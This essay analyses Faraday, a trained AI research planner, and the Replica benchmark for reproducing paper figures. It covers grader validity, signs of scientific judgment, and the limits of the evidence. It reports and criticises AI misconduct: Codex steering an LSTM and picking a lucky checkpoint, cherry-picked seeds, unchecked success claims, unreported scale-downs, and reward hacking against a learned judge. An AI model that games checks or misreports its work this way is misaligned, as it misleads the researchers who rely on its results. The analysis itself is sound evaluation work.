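Agreement between automatic grading and experts also depends on the type of question. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which applies rubrics to open research problems, scientists set conditions that a useful follow-up study had to meet. The automatic verdict on whether a submission met them matched the expert's in all 41 cases. Agreement fell when the experts judged the quality and importance of the work. For example, they criticized one paper for not guiding readers through its findings, which a rubric written in advance would probably not cover. Replica's rubrics include factual questions, such as whether an agent trained two networks, and questions much closer to judgments of quality, such as whether it chose a sensible scale-down.

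### Rubrics written by models

Grading hundreds of figures is affordable because a model writes the rubrics. In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how good such rubrics are for reproducing experiments. They converted existing rubrics into checklists and had two models write their own versions under four settings, some of which gave the model extra help. They compared these versions with the original rubrics in two ways.

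The first comparison was between the texts, to see whether the generated criteria meant the same as the originals. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) sets out a common way to do this. A program converts each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts two criteria as a match if their similarity is above 0.7. Precision P is the share of generated criteria that match an original, and recall R is the share of originals that have a match. The two combine into

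F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model writes 40 criteria, 30 of which match something in an original list of 20, and together they cover 12 of the 20. Then P is 0.75, R is 0.6 and F₁ is 0.67. F₁ measures how much of the wording corresponds, but not whether the eight missing criteria were the important ones.

The second comparison looked at the scores the two rubrics gave to the same work. The additional help substantially improved the agreement between these scores, and the best setting came close to the human baseline. Textual similarity improved less. So a generated rubric can give similar scores to an expert's without closely resembling it, and an evaluator who checks only the wording could reject a usable rubric.

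Hong and colleagues also found three recurring faults in the generated rubrics: they were often too finely divided, tended to give high scores, and adapted poorly to the paper's field.

The first fault probably matters less for Replica, whose sample rubrics have four broad sections instead of a long checklist. A tendency towards high scores would make a grade such as 0.76 less impressive than it looks, but it would change the ranking of agents only if some benefited more than others.

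A bigger concern is that the rubrics may be poorly adapted to a paper's field. All ten tasks in the judge comparison came from machine-learning papers, unlike Replica's held-out science tasks. A rubric for a weather forecast has to identify which simplifications a meteorologist would accept, and the experts' rankings of machine-learning figures provide no evidence about whether it does. Specialists could test this by ranking attempts at a random sample of the held-out figures before seeing the judge's scores.

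## What counts as a sign of scientific judgment

Before a rubric judge can reward scientific judgment, someone has to define what counts as evidence of it in an agent's record. Scientific judgment is skill at making research choices that the instructions and automatic tests leave open. A choice in a rollout is evidence of this skill when the agent had at least two permitted options, the options differed in how informative the result would be about the claim, and the agent chose the more informative one given the information it had at the time. One good choice could be luck, so the agent has to make such choices across papers.

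### Six signs in the record

The table lists six choices that fit this description. The last column shows how far the prompts in Replica already include instructions to make each choice, because an agent shows less judgment by following an instruction than by doing the same thing unprompted.

| Sign | What it looks like in a rollout | What the prompts already ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Running the mechanism under test | The plotted numbers come from the process that the claim is about | Real experiments, no hard-coded results, and the agent's own code for the paper's main contribution |
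| Cutting breadth first | The agent drops seeds or datasets before it touches the tested property | A faithful smaller version, with no advice on what to keep |
| Treating a failed run as information | The next run tests a particular explanation of the failure | Nothing specific |
| Abandoning a dead end | The agent stops a line of work on evidence, with time left for another | Faraday's own instructions say to "pivot quickly" |
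| Reporting a mismatch | The write-up states the disagreement with the paper and possible causes | A write-up of what the results show |
| Noticing several readings | The agent names an open choice that could change the result, and tests it if it can | A record of simplifications |

Two of these signs are easy to misread. An absurdly fast solution may mean that the task gives the answer away, as the rubric for the LSTM figure notes. Abandoning a dead end shows good judgment only if the agent still tests the original claim. If neither LSTM learns to time the spikes, trying a new training recipe is reasonable, but switching to a much easier task that both networks solve immediately no longer tests anything about peepholes.

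### Recall, engineering skill and obedience

An agent that recalls a published result, such as a factor of six, can adjust its experiment until it gets six. The obvious test for recall is to change the target. Falck and colleagues made altered tasks from ten papers, changing the caption, the gold plot and the paper's text together. Half of these tasks keep the claim but replace the data, and the other half change the claim, usually by reversing it. In the reversed version of the Adam paper, the correction step is unnecessary, so remembering the real paper does little to help an agent match the target.

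However, if the original claim is true, a sound experiment should often contradict the reversed one. An agent could still match the reversed claim by testing only settings where the correction step makes no difference. So unless the grader knows what a careful experiment would find, a high score on a reversed claim may reflect less judgment than honestly reporting a mismatch would.

Scientific judgment is different from engineering skill, which is the ability to make the code run. An agent can write flawless code for a comparison that doesn't test the claim. The two abilities are hard to separate in most rollouts because a crash ends the experiment before the later choices matter. Giving different planners the same coding agent helps. When Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with the same model before training, they used Codex as the programmer for both. The planner's instructions to Codex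 still involve some engineering knowledge, but most of the programming ability is the same for both planners.

Obedience is the most awkward of the three, because the task prompt forbids hard-coding and an agent that avoids it may only be following a rule. Faraday's system prompt contains a second warning, which Claude Code and Codex did not receive when they attempted the tasks themselves. If Faraday fabricates less than they do, the extra warning could be part of the reason. One could test for obedience by removing the rule and asking only for the figure.

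The rewritten instructions for Codex spell out most of the six signs, but the average score barely moved. Codex may have ignored the added rules, or a rule such as "keep the property that the figure tests" may not help an agent that can't work out which property that is. The second explanation would point to missing judgment, but we can't tell from the average score which is right.

### Three rollouts for one figure

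The ReLU figure, which is meant to show that networks learn about six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh neurons, is a good test case. The three rollouts below are hypothetical. Time is the number of passes through the training data a network takes to reach 25% training error.

The agent trains each network with five random seeds, with both learning rates properly tuned. The ReLU network needs 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 passes, and the tanh network needs 20, 22, 24, 24 and 30. The agent then plots the fastest ReLU run against the slowest tanh run and gets 30/5 = 6, which exactly matches the paper's ratio.

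**Honest miss.** The agent has the same ten runs but plots all of them. The averages are 6 and 24 passes, so it reports a factor of 4, says that the paper's factor is 6, and suggests that its smaller network may explain the difference.

**Wrong method.** The agent tunes the learning rate only for the ReLU network. The tanh network trains with a learning rate that is far too low and needs 36 passes on average, compared with 6 for ReLU. The agent reports every run and finds a sixfold difference, but part of that difference comes from the learning rate.

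The rollout that honestly reported a miss is the best evidence about the claim. It used the same code and computing time as the best-seed rollout, so neither engineering nor effort explains the difference between them.

It is less clear whether the best-seed rollout breaks the rules. Replica's prompt bans fabrication and requires agents to respect the spirit of the rules, but it also lets them check their plot against the rest of the paper and improve the plot, as long as the experiments are real. An agent might take that as permission to choose the seed that best fits the paper. The rewritten Codex instructions explicitly ban choosing a seed this way, but the ordinary prompt does not, so under the ordinary prompt, refusing to do it is better evidence of judgment than refusing to hard-code.

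| Grader | Best seed | Honest miss | Wrong method | Ranks the honest miss first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual resemblance | Match | Miss | Match | No |
| Number within 10% of six | Pass | Fail | Pass | No |
| Verdict on "ReLU learns faster" | Pass | Pass | Pass | No, a tie |
| Clean rerun, then a check on the number | Pass, if the package fixes the two seeds | Fail | Pass | No |
| Rubric judge with the full transcript | Loses credit if the judge finds the other eight runs | High score | Loses credit if the judge compares the learning rates | Only if it finds both faults |
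| Comparison with a plan written in advance | Departs from a plan to average the runs | Follows the plan | Passes unless the plan covers tuning | Not always |

The rubric judge has the whole transcript, so it has a fair chance of noticing the eight missing runs. The wrong method is harder to catch because nothing is missing and the fault is a single number in the settings. Human experts with the same material could also overlook it.

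A plan written in advance makes selective reporting much easier to see. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós et al., 2026) requires one from agents testing claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The agent sets out its hypothesis, data and analysis before it runs anything, and afterwards must compare what it did with what it planned. Graders score these stages and the final verdict against the records of human teams that had already tested each claim on new data.

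The verdict also follows a criterion fixed beforehand, usually a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Of the 39 claims, 20 met the criterion, so an agent that always accepted the paper's claim would be right 51% of the time. The same agent would probably be right much more often on Replica's famous papers.

### The astronomy study

In the ReLU example, one design is clearly right, but published papers often leave several defensible designs open. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined how much the results of such designs can differ. They had agents reproduce 14 astronomy studies, one from *The Astrophysical Journal* and 13 from *Nature*, all with public data and a widely accepted main conclusion. Separate agents read the paper, planned the work, wrote the code and checked the results, and a fifth agent settled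 disagreements.

Eleven of the 13 *Nature* papers had at least one ambiguity, meaning that reproducing the published number from the public material required a choice that the paper left open. One paper, for example, gives three different counts (330, 1,000 and 200) for the simulations behind what appears to be one test. Agents audited each paper twice, using different models, and a human expert reviewed the problems they reported.

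Eleven is a rough count because it depends on how the auditors classified each problem. The published list covers all 13 papers and doesn't mark the two that passed. It also includes problems in the agents' copy of the text, such as a particle count of "1,0243" that is probably 1,024³ without its superscript. In another entry, a planet's predicted and measured orbital periods differ by 133 times the error bar, a gap that reflects how far the planets are from exact resonance. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the entries as errors in the papers.

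They studied the fourteenth paper in much more depth. *The Poor Old Heart of the Milky Way* (Rix et al., 2022) reports that stars with few heavy elements are concentrated around the centre of our galaxy. Every attempt reproduced this conclusion, but the paper's stated selection rules gave nearly 30,000 stars, while its published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000. The agents also failed to reproduce the paper's value for how widely the stars are spread around the centre, about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light-years).

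The researchers then identified three choices that the paper did not settle: which of three definitions of the sample to use, whether to leave out the part of the sky near the galaxy's plane, and whether to correct the parallaxes. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses, which they fixed in advance. All 12 ran successfully. The spread ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one analysis gave about 2.70.

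A parallax is the tiny yearly shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth moves around the Sun. In the simplest case,

distance in kiloparsecs = 1 / parallax in milliarcseconds

The Gaia space telescope, which supplied the data, measures parallaxes with a small systematic error, and Rix and colleagues give a correction of +0.02 milliarcseconds. For a star at an apparent distance of 1 kiloparsec, the correction raises the parallax from 1.00 to 1.02 milliarcseconds and reduces the distance by only 2%. For a star at an apparent distance of 8.2 kiloparsecs, roughly as far as the galactic centre, it raises the parallax from 0.122 to 0.142 and reduces the distance to about 7.0 kiloparsecs. That shift of 1.2 kiloparsecs is nearly half the spread the agents were trying to measure.

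The agents had extracted the +0.02 from the paper, and their fitting code worked, but they didn't realize the number belonged in the fit until they saw its effect in the 12 results. This is a good example of a lapse of judgment because neither missing information nor weak programming explains it.

However, there is less evidence about the agents than about the paper. The posted version of the study leaves the model names and the number of runs blank, so readers can't tell which models failed or how often. The agents may also have had a large hint. According to the study, the researchers listed three options, including the parallax correction, so someone already suspected that it mattered.

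The single match also doesn't show that Rix and colleagues made those particular choices. Twelve results spread evenly over a range of 1.37 kiloparsecs would be about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so any published value in that range would lie within about 0.06 kiloparsecs of one of them. An agent that happened to try the matching analysis first would have looked successful without understanding the correction any better. An agent that tried one of the other 11 might have made no mistake that the paper could have helped it avoid.

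A better answer would report that the spread depends on the correction, and give the spread with and without it. If each fit takes seconds, an agent that doesn't know which choice matters can run every combination. With one hour and slow experiments, it can test perhaps one such choice, so it has to pick well.

### Are OmniQ's failures lapses of judgment?

Du and colleagues found three common failures with outside harnesses: unchecked claims of success, unreported cuts in problem size, and substitutes that needed less compute. Each could be a lapse of skill, judgment or honesty, depending on its cause.

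| Failure | Skill | Judgment | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success declared without validation | The agent tried to compare the results and its comparison code was faulty | It took a finished run for a correct one | It reported a check that it had not made |
| Cheaper substitute | It could not get the real computation to work | It thought that the substitute tested the same claim | It described the real method in its write-up anyway |
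| Smaller problem, not reported | Inefficient code forced the reduction | It overlooked that the effect depends on size | Its notes record the reduction but its write-up leaves it out |

Declaring success without validation looks mostly like poor judgment, because the agents had the paper and comparing a result with it is usually easy. Of the three behaviors, shrinking the problem without saying so is the most likely to involve dishonesty, since shrinking it can be sensible and the agent could have disclosed it in one sentence. But the agent may also have lost track of an early decision. Without the transcript, an agent's use of a substitute that needs less compute could have almost any explanation.

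Small changes to the task would help separate the causes. If an evaluator supplies working code for the required computation and the agent still uses a substitute, lack of skill is not the reason. If the agent lists the reduction as soon as someone asks how its work differs from the paper, it had not forgotten the reduction.

The harness also matters. Success rates varied widely across these harnesses even with the same DeepSeek model, so the lapses can't all be fixed traits of the model. A harness that rejected any submission without a comparison would eliminate the first failure, but making a comparison would no longer be a sign of judgment because it would be required.

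### Is judgment just what graders like?

Someone who accepts all six signs could still object that "judgment" is only a name for what graders like. If no automatic test can settle a choice, somebody has to evaluate it, and people disagree. The experts who ranked Replica rollouts agreed with one another on only 65% of pairs, although the tasks were chosen for being contentious. The objection is more serious for an agent trained on a judge's scores, because it learns whatever the judge rewards. Replica's rubrics already give credit for faithful scale-downs and honest misses, so scoring well on them and showing these signs are not independent evidence of judgment.

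The best reply is that a choice can be impossible to test when the agent makes it and still be open to testing later. Several of the signs allow this:

- If a scale-down was sound, the full-size experiment should usually point in the same direction.
- If the agent really ran the mechanism, removing it should remove the effect. A gap between two LSTM curves that survives without any peepholes must have another cause.
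- If the agent was right to abandon a line of work, a few more hours on it should seldom pay off.
- If the agent flagged the choices that matter, changing those should move the result more than changing the ones it ignored.
- If a reported mismatch was genuine, it should recur. In the ReLU example, new seeds and proper tuning should give a factor near 4 again, and the two perfect matches should disappear.

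No single check of this kind proves much, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. Evaluators would have to count outcomes over many tasks and compare them with a simple alternative, such as always trusting the paper. On the 39 claims of Nguyen and colleagues, coin-flipping would give about 19.5 correct verdicts with a standard deviation of 3.1, so an agent would need at least 26 to beat chance by two standard deviations. The checks also take a lot of compute, because testing a scale-down properly means running the full-size experiment that the agent was trying to avoid, although testing a random sample of tasks would be enough.

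Later experiments can't establish some of what people call taste, such as whether a design was elegant or a question was worth investigating. On those points, the sceptic is right that a grader's score measures agreement with the grader.

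## Whether the planner's results show judgment

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and on 60% of the 68 held-out tasks. On the held-out tasks, its average score was 6% above Claude's and 8% above that of GPT-5.5, which ran in Codex. Falck and colleagues made these comparisons at Inherent, the London company that developed Faraday and Replica.

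If the three agents were equally good, each would come first on about 23 of the held-out tasks. Faraday came first on about 41, which is very unlikely to be luck, even though tasks from the same paper aren't independent. But the lead is small. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an average gain of 6% is at most 0.06, and an agent could gain that much by scoring 0.3 higher on one of the judge's five dimensions. Faraday also failed to reproduce several results that Falck and colleagues believe to be sound.

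The published breakdown by dimension covers only the training tasks. On these, Faraday did better than both other agents on claim reproduction, visual fidelity and experimental depth. Experimental depth appears to be another name for the compute or effort dimension. Faraday only matched Claude on implementation fidelity and scientific integrity, which bear most directly on whether an agent ran the experiment that the claim is about. The averages therefore give little sign that Faraday is better than Claude at running the right experiment.

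### Four pairs of attempts

Falck and colleagues also read individual attempts to find out what Faraday did differently. They picked the tasks on which it beat the best attempt by Claude or Codex by the largest margins, and describe six of them. Even if two agents were equally good, chance would typically put one of them almost three standard deviations ahead on its best task out of 310. The examples therefore show what Faraday can do, but not how often it does it.

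One of them is a figure from the LSTM paper by Gers and colleagues, in which trained networks with peepholes produce a signal that switches between two levels at regular times. Training failed at first in both attempts. In Faraday's attempt, the coding tool tried to build the network by hand instead of training it. Faraday stopped it and found a training recipe that worked. Codex, working alone, used the starting weights and extra terms in the training objective to steer its network towards the desired signal. It then selected a saved version of the network that happened to show the right result.

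This pair is the most informative because Codex did the programming and took a shortcut in both attempts, but Faraday was there to refuse it in only one. Faraday's instructions forbid hard-coding expected results, which may have prompted the refusal, but they don't explain how to get an LSTM to train.

Voyager is a 2024 system in which a language model plays Minecraft. As it explores the game, it saves the skills it learns as small programs in a library. The figure shows whether these skills help with crafting tasks the system has not seen. Faraday had the system acquire its skills in a separate phase, then tested them on new tasks. The best Claude attempt filled the library by hand and included skills that solve the target tasks, so its plot could have looked the same even if exploration had taught the system nothing.

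ChemVAE, from 2018, searches for molecules with useful properties. A neural network converts each molecule into a point in a space of numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts which points will score well, and the network converts those points back into molecules. This last step lets the method propose molecules that are not in its data. Faraday built a network that could convert points back into molecules, and substituted the nearest known molecule whenever the output was invalid. Codex's representation could not be converted back, so every molecule in its figure came from the data set. Faraday's version is more faithful, but how much more depends on how often it used the substitute. If most outputs were invalid, its figure would also consist mainly of known molecules.

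The last pair comes from GNoME, a 2023 project to discover new materials. The figure is meant to show that models predict the forces on atoms in unfamiliar materials better when they have had more pretraining data. It includes a robustness test in which a model fine-tuned on low-temperature data makes predictions at high temperature, where atoms move further from their usual positions. Faraday ran this test and repeated the experiment five times at every training-set size. The best Codex attempt used one seed per size. It also generated the low- and high-temperature data with a single function call that had no temperature setting, so one axis of its figure described a temperature change that had not happened. Running more experiments would have added seeds but would not have corrected this mistake.

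Codex produced the weaker attempt in at least four of the six published examples, and only the Voyager example names Claude. This fits the scores by dimension, where Claude matched Faraday on implementation fidelity. The examples are good evidence that Faraday sometimes avoids shortcuts that Codex takes, but much weaker evidence that Faraday differs from Claude.

Other researchers have seen similar shortcuts. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with a series of six agents. Three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The paper lists "implementation drift under execution pressure" as a recurring fault, a phrase that also fairly describes what Codex did when its LSTM would not train.

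### The argument for learned judgment

According to Inherent's announcement, reproducing research requires "research taste", the judge captures the taste of experts, and training on the judge's scores made Faraday a more rigorous scientist. To conclude from the results that Faraday has learned scientific judgment, one has to accept four premises:

1. The judge's score measures judgment.
2. Training caused Faraday's higher score.
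3. The improvement carries over to work that differs from the training tasks.
4. Experts prefer Faraday's work when they don't know which agent produced it.

### The same judge for training and testing

The rubric judge that graded the comparison had also supplied the reward throughout Faraday's training. Claude and Codex had no comparable opportunity to adapt to this judge. The judge and Faraday's coding tool both run on GPT-5.5.

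Suppose that an attempt's score is q + b, where q is the quality of the science and b is any credit that the judge gives for other reasons, such as a style of write-up it favours. Training raises the total in whichever way is easiest. Faraday's lead over another agent is then

(difference in q) + (difference in b)

and the scores alone can't separate the two parts.

Faraday had many chances to learn b, since its training took 659 steps of 80 attempts each, or nearly 53,000 attempts in total. Because every task has its own rubric, a lead on the held-out tasks could come from a preference that the judge applies to every task, but not from a strange criterion in one rubric.

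Codex hardly improved with the rewritten instructions, which is some evidence against this explanation. The instructions drew on the judge's comments and contain a lot of advice on scoring well, such as a warning that a seed count that contradicts the files "halves the write-up score". If Faraday's lead came only from knowing what the judge likes, they should have closed some of the gap. But the explanation could still be right, because repeated training can establish habits that a model does not adopt from a long list of rules.

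Falck and colleagues argue that their method may also reduce a model's incentive for reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the intended work. An automatic test is a fixed target, whereas their judge evaluates the whole finished attempt. This probably makes it harder to exploit a loophole in a single task. But a judge's general preferences can be as stable as an automatic test, and a model can learn them over thousands of attempts. Falck and colleagues leave open whether the method reduces reward hacking at larger scales.

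The claim that the score measures judgment also relies on the earlier study with experts, in which the judge agreed with an individual expert on about 60% of pairs. Those tasks were unusually contentious, but 60% agreement is low enough that b remains quite possible.

### What training changed

The cleanest comparison is between Faraday and the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, which ran in the same harness and scored lowest of all the agents. Training is the only systematic difference between the two, so it clearly caused a substantial gain.

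However, not all of that gain has to be judgment. The untrained planner did worse than Codex alone, even though it had Codex to do its programming. It must have been getting in the way. A planner that forgets to tell Codex about the time limit or the GPU, for example, can easily spoil the work. Let U be the average score of the untrained planner, C that of Codex alone, and F that of Faraday. The gain from training is

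F − U = (C − U) + (F − C)

The part C − U only brings the planner up to the level of its own coding tool, and the planner might achieve that just by learning to write clear requests. The part F − C is what Faraday adds to Codex, and it is about 8% of Codex's score on the held-out tasks.

The 24 rounds of rewriting tested whether better instructions could produce the same 8%. Their failure is some evidence against this, but the test was much smaller than Faraday's training. The rewriting covered the training tasks about once, while Faraday's training covered them about 27 times. Codex also still worked as a single agent, with no reviewer for its decisions. The table shows which combinations have published results.

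| Planning | Programming | Result on Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Codex does both | Codex | Below Faraday |
| Codex does both, with rewritten instructions | Codex | Hardly better than before |
| Untrained Qwen | Codex | Lowest of all |
| Faraday | Codex | Highest |
| GPT-5.5 or Claude as a separate planner | Codex | None published |
| Codex does both, with as many tokens as Faraday | Codex | None published |

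The most important missing comparison is with GPT-5.5 as a separate planner directing Codex. In the LSTM example, a second copy of GPT-5.5 assigned to review the work might also have refused the hand-built network. If GPT-5.5 directing Codex did as well as Faraday, then Faraday's advantage over Codex alone would come from dividing the work between two agents. Training would still have been useful, because it would have brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one as a planner, but it would not have given Faraday any judgment that the larger model lacked.

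Differences between harnesses can be large enough to matter here. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested four models and four scaffolds (another name for harnesses) on 48 social-science papers whose results people had already reproduced. Performance varied substantially between scaffolds as well as between models.

Total inference was not equal either. Falck and colleagues set Faraday's coding tool to the same level of reasoning effort as Codex alone, but Faraday also uses tokens of its own and can run several Codex sessions in parallel. One hour of Faraday's time can therefore contain more than an hour of Codex's work. Faraday's advantage is concentrated in experimental depth and claim reproduction. The extra work would most likely show up as more seeds, conditions and checks, which add experimental depth. Claim reproduction is harder to improve just by doing more.

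### New fields in a familiar format

Faraday had never trained on the fields in the held-out set, such as weather forecasting and structural biology. Falck and colleagues conclude that it acquired a "transferable way of approaching" these tasks rather than memorising a specialised procedure. Faraday had the highest average in every field, and in its announcement Inherent describes Faraday's advantage as especially pronounced in structural biology and materials science, both held-out fields. A model that had only learned procedures for particular machine-learning papers would be unlikely to achieve these results.

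But the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks only in subject. They use the same prompt, files, time limit, coding tool and judge. Some useful habits are specific to that format, such as starting the write-up early, saving every version of the figure and listing each simplification. These would help as much with a paper on hurricanes as with one on image recognition. The subjects are also closer to the training tasks than they sound, because the papers apply AI to science. The ChemVAE and GNoME tasks both involve training neural networks, which Faraday had been practising.

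The fall from 73% on the training tasks to 60% on the held-out tasks could mean that part of the lead depends on familiarity with particular tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is about two standard errors if every task is treated as independent, and less if related tasks are grouped.

Inherent also reports that Faraday has less difficulty with recent papers than other agents do, and presents this as skill on work its base model had not seen. But the published trend by year comes from the training tasks. By the end of training, Faraday had attempted each of those tasks more than 200 times, so it was familiar with them even though its base model was not. Recent papers in the held-out set would be a better test, as would tasks in a different format. Falck and colleagues did try altered claims and longer experiments, but with the same judge.

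### What the experts preferred

Eleven experts compared the three agents blind. For each task, an expert ranked one attempt each by Faraday, Claude and Codex. Faraday came first in 29 of the 41 rankings (71%), compared with about 14 expected if the experts had chosen at random. They placed it above Claude in 80% of the rankings and above Codex in 88%.

Falck and colleagues used only attempts that the judge had scored at least 0.2 higher for Faraday than for both of the others. The study therefore tests whether experts agree with the judge when it scores Faraday clearly higher. It cannot show whether experts prefer Faraday's work in general, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge.

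Suppose two agents are equally good on average but vary from attempt to attempt. Experts will mostly prefer whichever agent did much better in the cases selected for comparison. The rankings published for Faraday are what one would expect from a reasonably accurate judge, whether Faraday's average lead is large, small or zero.

The experts' rankings support the premise that the score measures something experts value, at least for large differences. But Faraday did not come first in 12 of the 41 rankings, although the judge had considered it the clear winner in all of them. Of the study's 29 tasks, 18 came from the training set. The other 11 were scientific tasks that a general machine-learning expert could assess, so none of the verdicts required a specialist in chemistry or weather forecasting.

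A study of average preference would use randomly selected held-out tasks and a random attempt by each agent. If experts prefer Faraday's attempt to Claude's 60% of the time, the study would need about 194 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. This would take a lot of expert time, but the earlier judge study had already collected 76 rankings of six attempts each.

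### The moments of insight

Falck and colleagues also looked for moments of insight in their plots of Faraday's scores over time. The plots show the best of its eight attempts at each of nine randomly chosen held-out tasks. The researchers counted a moment of insight whenever a new version of the figure scored higher than all the earlier ones, and Claude Opus 5 labeled what Faraday had discovered.

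This definition would find insights even in an attempt that was not improving. If the scores of k versions come in random order, the chance that version i is the best so far is 1/i. The expected number of new bests after the first version is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

which is about 1.7 for eight versions. Noise in the judge's scores could add to the count. The method also can't distinguish an idea about the science from a bug fix or a clearer plot, except through Claude's labels.

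Choosing the strongest of eight attempts makes the curves look even better. If scores are normally distributed, the best of eight averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The labels may well describe real discoveries, and reading them is a sensible way to generate hypotheses about what Faraday does. But without equivalent curves for Claude, Codex or the untrained planner, the analysis can't show that training made such discoveries more common.

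Falck and colleagues go further and conclude that Faraday has learned to value insights "intrinsically", because it improves its figures without seeing the judge's score. However, almost any model trained with rewards keeps doing what it learned after the rewards stop. A model trained to play chess still looks for good moves when it is no longer rewarded for winning. Faraday's behavior without a reward shows that the training had a lasting effect, but it is little evidence of what Faraday values. Stronger evidence would be Faraday continuing to look for better explanations where doing so had never raised its score.

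### What emerged and what the reward paid for

Judgment could emerge from training in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, the reward specifies a good result and the model learns for itself how to produce one. In the strong sense, the model also makes good choices that the reward never covered. The table compares the behaviours described above with what the judge and the instructions already require.

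| Behaviour | What already encourages it | What would go beyond the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Running the real mechanism | Credit for implementation fidelity, and rules against fabrication | Doing so when the judge could not detect a shortcut |
| Adding seeds and conditions | Credit for experimental effort | Leaving them out when a less impressive experiment would be more informative |
| Stopping the coding tool's shortcut | Credit for the final result, and extra weight on turns that delegate work | Catching a kind of shortcut that never came up in training |
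| Improving the figure repeatedly | The judge looks at every saved version | Checking a result that already scores well and might turn out to be wrong |

The published evidence supports the weak sense reasonably well. Faraday's rules prohibited hard-coding a result, but nobody told it how to supervise a coding agent in the middle of a failed experiment or how to repair that particular network's training. Learning this from scores on finished attempts is a real achievement. People also learn judgment partly from supervisors and reviewers who criticise their work, so a behaviour can still count as judgment even if the reward favoured it.

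The strong sense has no direct support so far. One way to test it would be to remove a criterion, such as credit for reporting a mismatch with the paper, from every rubric and instruction and then train the planner again. If the retrained planner still reported mismatches more often than the untrained model, it would have generalised from other aspects of good research. If it stopped reporting them, the original behaviour was probably a response to that part of the reward.

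### Comments from the original authors

For four of the papers, Falck and colleagues asked authors to comment on Faraday's reproduction of one of their figures. Two of the papers, *A Generalist Agent* and *The AI Scientist*, were in the training set. The other two, ChemVAE and a 2012 paper on predicting the energy of molecules, were held-out chemistry papers.

The authors' comments were mixed. They thought that parts of the figures looked very good and that the code for one method was correct. One said that Faraday's implementation followed an equation in the paper more closely, and another praised its "nice and clever toy task design". But they also criticised a badly written paragraph about pretraining data and some unnecessarily convoluted calculations, and one author thought that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

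The two comments on the choice of problem are the best evidence about judgment. One is praise, and the other criticizes the problem as too easy, which is serious because an easy problem may hide the difference the figure is meant to show. Four authors are too few to tell how often Faraday chooses a suitable problem. They commented only on Faraday's work, so we don't know whether they would have liked Claude's better.

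### No results from outside Inherent

i-SCOOP, a technology website, points out that no independent institution has validated Faraday's results. Inc. Russia notes that Replica tests the ability to rebuild individual experiments, and not scientific ability in general. There seem to be no detailed replies from other research groups yet, and no independent rerun of the comparison.

Both models that Faraday beat are also out of date. OpenAI has since introduced GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has followed Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. None of these newer models appears to have a published score on Replica. Their results on other tests suggest that one new generation could erase a lead of 6% to 8%. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for Sol, and Opus 5.5 reproduced about 8 percentage points more of the OmniQ studies than Opus 5.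 These scales are not comparable with Replica's, so this is only a rough indication.

Faraday could benefit from newer models too, by using one as its coding tool. An earlier version of Faraday, trained only with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, scored higher when it used GPT-5.5 instead. A new comparison could run the same current model alone, under Faraday's direction, and under the direction of a second copy of itself. This would update the results and add the missing test of a frontier model as planner.

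## Whether the skill extends to larger experiments and open research

In the main comparison, every task Faraday attempted fitted into an hour and involved a result somebody had already found. Falck and colleagues expect the skill to extend further, describing replication as "the first step in a curriculum of increasing underspecification towards innovation". An agent that fills the gaps in a paper has to design parts of the experiment itself, and a researcher with a new question has to design all of it. Many people do start their research careers by reproducing existing results, as Falck and colleagues point out, but they usually have years of supervision as well, so their later work can't be credited to reproduction alone.

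The main reason to doubt that the skill extends to open research is that an agent reproducing a figure still has choices to make, but already knows that the question was worth asking, that some method answered it, and roughly what the answer was. When Faraday's LSTM would not train, it could assume that a working recipe existed, because Gers and colleagues had trained such a network. A researcher with a new idea can't assume this, and so would need to respond differently to the same failed run.

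The difference shows up in the odds that a claim is true after an experiment finds no effect:

odds after = odds before × P(no effect found if true) / P(no effect found if false)

Suppose a weak test misses a real effect 80% of the time and a strong test misses it 10% of the time. Both tests correctly find nothing 95% of the time when there is no effect. These rates and the starting probabilities below are invented.

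| | Before the test | After a weak test finds nothing | After a strong test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim from a well-known paper | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| New idea | 10% | 9% | 1% |

An agent reproducing the well-known claim can keep trying without working out how weak its test was, because the claim is probably true in every column. An agent testing a new idea needs to know how strong its test was, because finding nothing is a good reason to drop the idea if the test was strong but hardly a reason if it was weak. Replica gives agents little practice at this decision, since nearly all its figures come from results that somebody obtained.

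### Eight experiments at full size

Falck and colleagues tested Faraday on larger experiments, using one figure from each of eight papers outside its training set. Five papers applied AI to science and three were about machine learning. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the time and hardware each figure needed at its original size, up to a limit of eight hours on eight B300s, a newer Nvidia GPU. That limit is 64 GPU-hours, or 448 times the one-seventh of a GPU-hour in an ordinary Replica task, and the B300s are also faster.

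The rubric judge scored Faraday higher than Claude on average and on five of the eight figures. Each agent made only one attempt per figure. If the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win on five or more figures 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that Faraday is better at full size. Nobody compared the judge with human experts on these longer attempts. If the judge had its usual ten minutes, it could have rerun only about 2% of an eight-hour experiment.

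The test is more informative about whether Faraday can work on long tasks at all. Faraday trained on 30-minute tasks for the first 382 steps and on one-hour tasks after that, yet it remained competitive with Claude on tasks of up to eight hours. Three of the papers also came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, which limits how much recall could have helped.

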